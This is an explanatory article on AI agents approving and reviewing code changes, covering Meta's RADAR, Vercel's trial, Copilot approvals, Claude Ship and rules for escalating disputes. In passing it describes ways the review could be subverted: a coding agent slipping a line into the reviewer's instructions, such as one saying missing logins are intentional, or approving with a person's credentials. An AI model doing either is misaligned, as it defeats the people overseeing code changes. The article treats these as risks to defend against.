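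Next, a language model reads the code and classifies each part of the change as safe or risky. Removing dead code, reformatting and adding tests count as safe, while logic errors, security holes and substantial restructuring count as risky. The reviewer approves the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

Adams and colleagues also list deterministic validation (checks that don't depend on a model's judgement) but describe it only briefly. For a human author's diff, the results of automated builds and tests must be in an allowed state. RACER runs its own verification before submitting a diff.

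An agent's diff that passes every stage lands after a set delay, during which a person can still reject it. Human authors have two levels of clearance. The lower level lets the author land the diff immediately and have a person review it afterwards. The higher level also removes that review.

Some diffs, such as those produced by deterministic codemods, skip the AI reviewer. These programs make the same mechanical edit wherever they run, so Meta can review each program once instead of every diff it produces.

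RADAR has no arbiter for disagreements between its stages. If the risk score is low but the AI reviewer finds a bug, the diff goes to a person. Any pipeline can start with the same escalation rule, letting agents approve a change on their own only when no check has flagged a problem.

### Why RADAR's low incident rate says little about its reviewer

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. The diffs it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These are good results for the whole system, but they don't measure the AI reviewer, because RADAR selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

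The risk score alone could produce much of the difference. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs would then cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the rate for flagged diffs, even if nobody reviewed either group. RADAR's limits are usually much stricter than in this example, and it applies several other filters.

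The denominator may also make the result look better than it is. The rates cover every diff that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. Authors may have abandoned some of these, and nobody can revert a diff that never landed. If all the reverts came from diffs that RADAR landed, the revert rate for those diffs would be about 1.6 times the reported rate, or roughly half the rate for other diffs.

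Meta also raised the risk limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change increased approvals without harming safety, but they give no approval rate from before it, and their safety figures combine both periods. A team considering the same change would need the revert and incident rates for diffs between the 25th and 50th risk percentiles, which the new limit added.

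The researchers measured speed with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, but nobody outside Meta can check that because the full model isn't published. The researchers report that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. They also report that the median time from publication to closing fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took over 330% longer.

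A fairer test of the AI reviewer would randomly assign diffs that had passed every other stage, half to people and half to the AI. A test with deliberately planted defects would also help, because diffs this safe are rarely reverted.

### Vercel's three phases

Vercel partly avoids this problem by comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes within one risk class. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository that holds the company's website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one.

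Over half of those human approvals had no comments, and 18% took less than five minutes. Vercel concluded that much of the review was achieving nothing, though some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

The company built a classifier that reads the title, description and code of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk. Changes to styling, documentation, tests or switched-off features are low risk. Whatever the classifier decides, a change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and a person must review files with a designated owner.

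The classifier assesses what kind of code a change touches, not whether the code works. Vercel describes no separate AI check for bugs before low-risk changes are approved. Vercel's results are therefore better evidence for dropping mandatory review of low-risk changes than for replacing human reviewers with AI reviewers.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

| Phase | What the classifier did | Who approved changes |
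|---|---|---|
| Silent | Labelled every change while the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt | People |
| Visible | Posted its label and reasons, with a link for reporting mistakes | People |
| Enforced | Approved low-risk changes and posted warnings on high-risk ones | The agent for low risk, people for high risk |

The trial had stop conditions, set before it began. It would end if reverts rose above 5.1% of changes, if rollbacks of deployed software rose above 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system. Both thresholds were three times the usual rate.

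In the enforced phase, 671 low-risk changes merged without human review, and none were reverted. People chose to review another 513 low-risk changes, two of which were later reverted. Mean merge time across the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

The two groups weren't randomised. Engineers may have asked for review when they were less sure of a change, so the reviewed group could have been riskier. There were also too few reverts to show that skipping review was safer. If reverts were equally likely in both groups, two reverts would both fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. And 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments, so the trial mostly compared changes that nobody reviewed with changes that someone approved without comment.

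The 5.1% revert limit would have been a weak safeguard if applied only to low-risk changes, because it would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671. Vercel also mentions a 1% safety threshold, which would have allowed six, much closer to the number the team would want to notice.

The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The system correctly labelled the change high risk and sent it to a person, who reviewed, approved and merged it, so correct routing didn't ensure a correct decision. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, but the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%. Reviewers did raise security concerns more often, in 27.2% of high-risk reviews compared with 6.3% before, perhaps partly because they knew from the classifier's warning what to look for.

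The classifier also missed some dangerous changes, labelling 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as low risk. The rule about designated owners should catch some of these.

Vercel sells the agent it was testing, and nobody independent has confirmed its figures. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports a similar result at the software company Customer.io, where 500 AI-approved changes went through without a production incident and merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. The true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

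### Turning approval rules into escalation rules

A team can use the same approach for disputes, but it should classify the disagreement as well as the change. Reviewers may disagree about a harmless comment in a payments file, or about a missing login in a change that looks routine. The classifier needs to read the conflicting findings and estimate the worst result of ruling for either side.

The first consideration should be how much harm a wrong ruling could do. A person should decide any dispute where a mistake could expose customer records, lose money or cause other harm that the team can't undo, however confident the agents are. Fixed rules based on file paths can catch some of these disputes when a classifier misses them. Any reviewer should be able to raise a dispute's risk class, but only a person should be able to lower it.

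That last rule can create a lot of unnecessary work. If each of seven reviewers wrongly raises the class of 5% of changes, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will do so on 30% of changes. The pipeline can reduce this work by requiring any reviewer who raises a change's class to name the harm and the line of code that could cause it.

Where a dispute goes still depends on its type. Requirements disputes go to the product's owner. Factual disputes go to a test first, even when the stakes are high, so that a person who has to rule later can see the result. An agent can settle a dispute over severity if a policy sets the acceptable level of risk. Otherwise, someone accountable for the risk should decide.

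Uncertainty is a separate reason to escalate, because some disputes look harmless but are hard to decide. Signs of uncertainty include a coordinator that changes its ruling when the two sides appear in reverse order, or reviewers that cite contradictory test results. A limit on rounds catches disputes that the other rules miss. Contrast Security's test of whether the number of blocking findings is falling is a useful refinement of that limit.

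If the named arbiter doesn't respond within a set time, the dispute should go to the substitute, and the change should stay unmerged. For an urgent repair, waiting may be more dangerous than merging, so the engineer on call should have the authority to decide.

Vercel's phases work well for introducing these rules. In the silent phase, people settle every dispute while software records where the rules would have sent it and how the agent would have ruled. The team can then see how many disputes each person would receive before anyone depends on the system. In the visible phase, people see the proposed route and can correct it, but the agent's ruling should stay hidden until they have made their own. The team then lets the agent rule on one harmless class of dispute and adds others as evidence accumulates.

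### Setting a guaranteed rate of agreement

The silent phase also provides the data for selective judging, in which an agent rules only on disputes where it is likely to agree with a person. The agent gives each ruling a confidence score, and disputes with scores below a cut-off go to a person. The team chooses the cut-off by testing it on past disputes, which allows a statistical guarantee about how often the agent agrees with people.

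Suppose a team wants the agent to agree with people on at least 90% of the disputes it decides. It collects 300 disputes that people settled without seeing the agent's view, and has the agent rule on all of them. It then tries the strictest cut-off and relaxes it one step at a time. At each step, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, at 95% confidence, and stops when that limit goes above 10%. The figures here are invented, but the limits follow from them:

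| Minimum confidence | Disputes the agent decides | Disagreements with people | Disagreement rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 8 out of 10 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| 7 out of 10 | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 11.3% |

The team chooses a cut-off of 8. At 7, the agent disagreed with people only 7.2% of the time, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. With the cut-off at 8, the agent can decide 40% of disputes, and people decide the rest. The fixed order matters because a team that tried many cut-offs and picked the best-looking one could easily pick one that did well by chance. With this procedure, the chance of choosing a cut-off with a true disagreement rate above 10% is at most 5%.

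The guarantee holds even if the agent's confidence score is inaccurate. If the score is useless, high-confidence rulings will be no better than the rest, and the agent will usually fail the test unless it agrees with people on nearly everything. RADAR's reviewer also needs a confidence of 8 out of 10, but a cut-off like that has no guarantee until someone tests it on a suitable sample.

The guarantee depends on future disputes resembling the sample. A new model, a rewritten prompt, a different product or an attacker who learns what kind of code makes the agent confident can invalidate it. Related disputes also provide less information than independent ones, so if 50 of the 300 came from the same misunderstanding, the sample would effectively be much smaller.

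An agent can agree with people and still be wrong. Suppose each dispute has two possible rulings, people are wrong on 6% of them, and the agent disagrees with people on 10%. The agent's error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if it disagreed on every dispute that people got wrong, to 16%, if it repeated all their mistakes. If people rubber-stamped the sample, an agent could meet the guarantee by repeating their careless rulings.

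The promised rate is also an average across all disputes, so an agent could meet it while getting most payment disputes wrong, if those were rare. The team should calibrate each class of dispute separately, or leave the most dangerous classes to people regardless of the agent's score.

### Who has the formal power to approve

An agent's ruling can count toward the requirements for merging only if the platform allows it, as GitHub now does. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by Copilot, the company's AI assistant, includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. That assessment doesn't count toward the requirements, but if an administrator turns on approvals, Copilot can also submit one that counts toward the required number. The feature was in public preview in September 2026 and is off by default. Administrators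 can restrict it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval.

Copilot is poorly suited to settling disputes about its own findings. A developer can overrule a finding, but according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can't see replies to its review comments and may repeat a comment in a later review after someone has closed it.

The same documentation describes a more serious risk. Copilot reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, so people can test new instructions before merging them. But a coding agent could also change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as its code, for instance by adding a line that says missing logins are intentional. A team that lets Copilot approve changes should require a person to approve any edit to these files.

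Anthropic changed its position during 2026. Its March announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, said that its reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". Claude Ship, launched later that year, includes an agent that can approve them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can merge without human action, given the right policy and with GitHub's automatic merging switched on.

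Claude Ship divides the work among several agents. Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward fixes them and deals with failing tests, and Claude Approvals decides whether the policy allows the change. PR Steward can't approve or merge anything, according to Help Net Security. This stops an agent from approving its own repairs, but the agents may still share blind spots, especially if Claude also wrote the code. Because the policy is in plain language, a team could try adding a rule about disputes, such as requiring a person's approval when an agent closes a blocking finding without changing the code.

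Anthropic says that merged pull requests on its Claude Code team more than doubled from June to September, while the share that people reverted fell by over 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. In ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, the company describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the figures don't show what the approval agent contributed. They are also Anthropic's own figures, and the company warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

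PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, has proposed a more limited arrangement in its policy on AI coding (PyTorch, 2026). An open-source version of RADAR would approve only changes by maintainers who already have approval rights over the files. These maintainers would be spared the wait for approval, and no one would gain new authority over the files. Meta's own RADAR excludes open-source code, so we can't judge from its record how well the method would work on PyTorch.

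### Keeping authorship and approval separate

Separation of duties means that no one person can both make a change and approve it. An agentic pipeline can break this rule without anyone noticing, because one person may direct the agent that writes the code and control the agent that approves it.

When Copilot has written a change and asks someone to review it, GitHub doesn't count that person's approval toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. A team that has turned on Copilot approvals should test whether Copilot can be that other reviewer, because the same product would then both write and approve the change.

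Requiring a certain number of approvals doesn't guarantee that any of them came from a person. Anthropic's lesson on code review recommends requiring approval from code owners instead, with an owner for every path and only people as owners. It also recommends cancelling approvals when new commits arrive, preventing anyone from bypassing the rules, and keeping owners' login credentials away from agents. Credentials matter because, according to the AI coding vendor Charlie Labs, GitHub can't distinguish a person from an agent using that person's account or access token.

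GitHub's announcement and documentation of Copilot approvals don't mention code owners, so a team should check on a test repository whether Copilot's approval can satisfy a code-owner rule. For the most sensitive files, the team can also require approvals from a named group of reviewers, using the rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). For example, a change to authentication could need two approvals from the security team.

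Older automation may also be able to approve pull requests. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its automation service, from doing so, but left these approvals enabled by default at the time to avoid breaking existing systems. Administrators should check the current setting before relying on an approval count.

It is less certain whether agent approvals satisfy an auditor. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent, documented process for authorising, testing and approving changes, but don't specifically require one person to review another's work. It says it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a standard for auditing how service companies protect data, throughout the trial. Its head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system and co-wrote the account, so the view is informed but not impartial. Meta is more cautious and keeps RADAR away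 from code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. A team with legal or contractual obligations should consult its auditor before enforcing a new rule, and share the results of the silent phase.

An agent's approval can leave a better record than a person's. Vercel says 52% of approvals under its old system had no documentation, whereas the classifier records its evidence and reasoning for every change. Anthropic recommends using the pull request as the audit record, since it holds the findings, fixes and approvals. For a dispute, the record should also contain each reviewer's first verdict, the rule used to choose the arbiter, the ruling and its reasons, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy. A copy should be stored where the agents can't edit it.

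A written reason still isn't proof of a sound decision, so an auditor needs to compare a sample of the records with the code.

### A rule set and the signs for withdrawing authority

The software works down this table and stops at the first row that applies. The change still needs the approval its risk class requires, no matter who settles the dispute.

| Situation | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
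| A sound test or reproduction answers the question | The evidence |
| Neither the specification nor a policy says what the product should do | The product's owner |
| A wrong ruling could cause harm that the team can't undo, or would remove a security control | A named person with authority over the risk |
| The agent's confidence is below its tested cut-off, or its ruling changes when the order is reversed | A person who knows the code |
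| Two rounds have passed without a fall in blocking findings | A person who knows the code |
| None of the above | The coordinator agent, with a random sample going to a person as well |

To check whether the agent's authority is still justified, people rule on the disputes in the random sample without seeing the agent's answers, and the team compares their rulings with the agent's. If the sample no longer supports the promised rate of agreement, the agent should lose its authority over that class of dispute until the team has found out why.

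Serious incidents call for a faster response. RADAR's operators can pause automation for a use case that triggers a safety incident, and a runbook must go 60 days without an incident to qualify. A team can likewise suspend an agent from ruling on a class of dispute as soon as someone traces serious harm to one of its rulings there, and then investigate.

Reverts are more common and need a numerical limit. Suppose an agent settles 200 disputes a month and people usually revert about 2% of the resulting changes, or four. An alarm triggered by nine or more reverts in a month would be false in about 2% of months at that rate. If the true rate tripled to 6%, the same alarm would have about an 85% chance of detecting the increase in the first month. With only 20 disputes a month, the team would have to combine several months of data or rely more on planted defects.

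Other warning signs can appear before a bad result. A sudden fall in escalations may mean the agent has stopped recognising difficult cases. An agent that edits its own reviewer's instructions, or uses a person's credentials to approve a change, should lose its authority immediately. A new model, prompt or policy invalidates the earlier tests, so the agent should return to the silent phase, with people making the rulings, until it passes the tests again.
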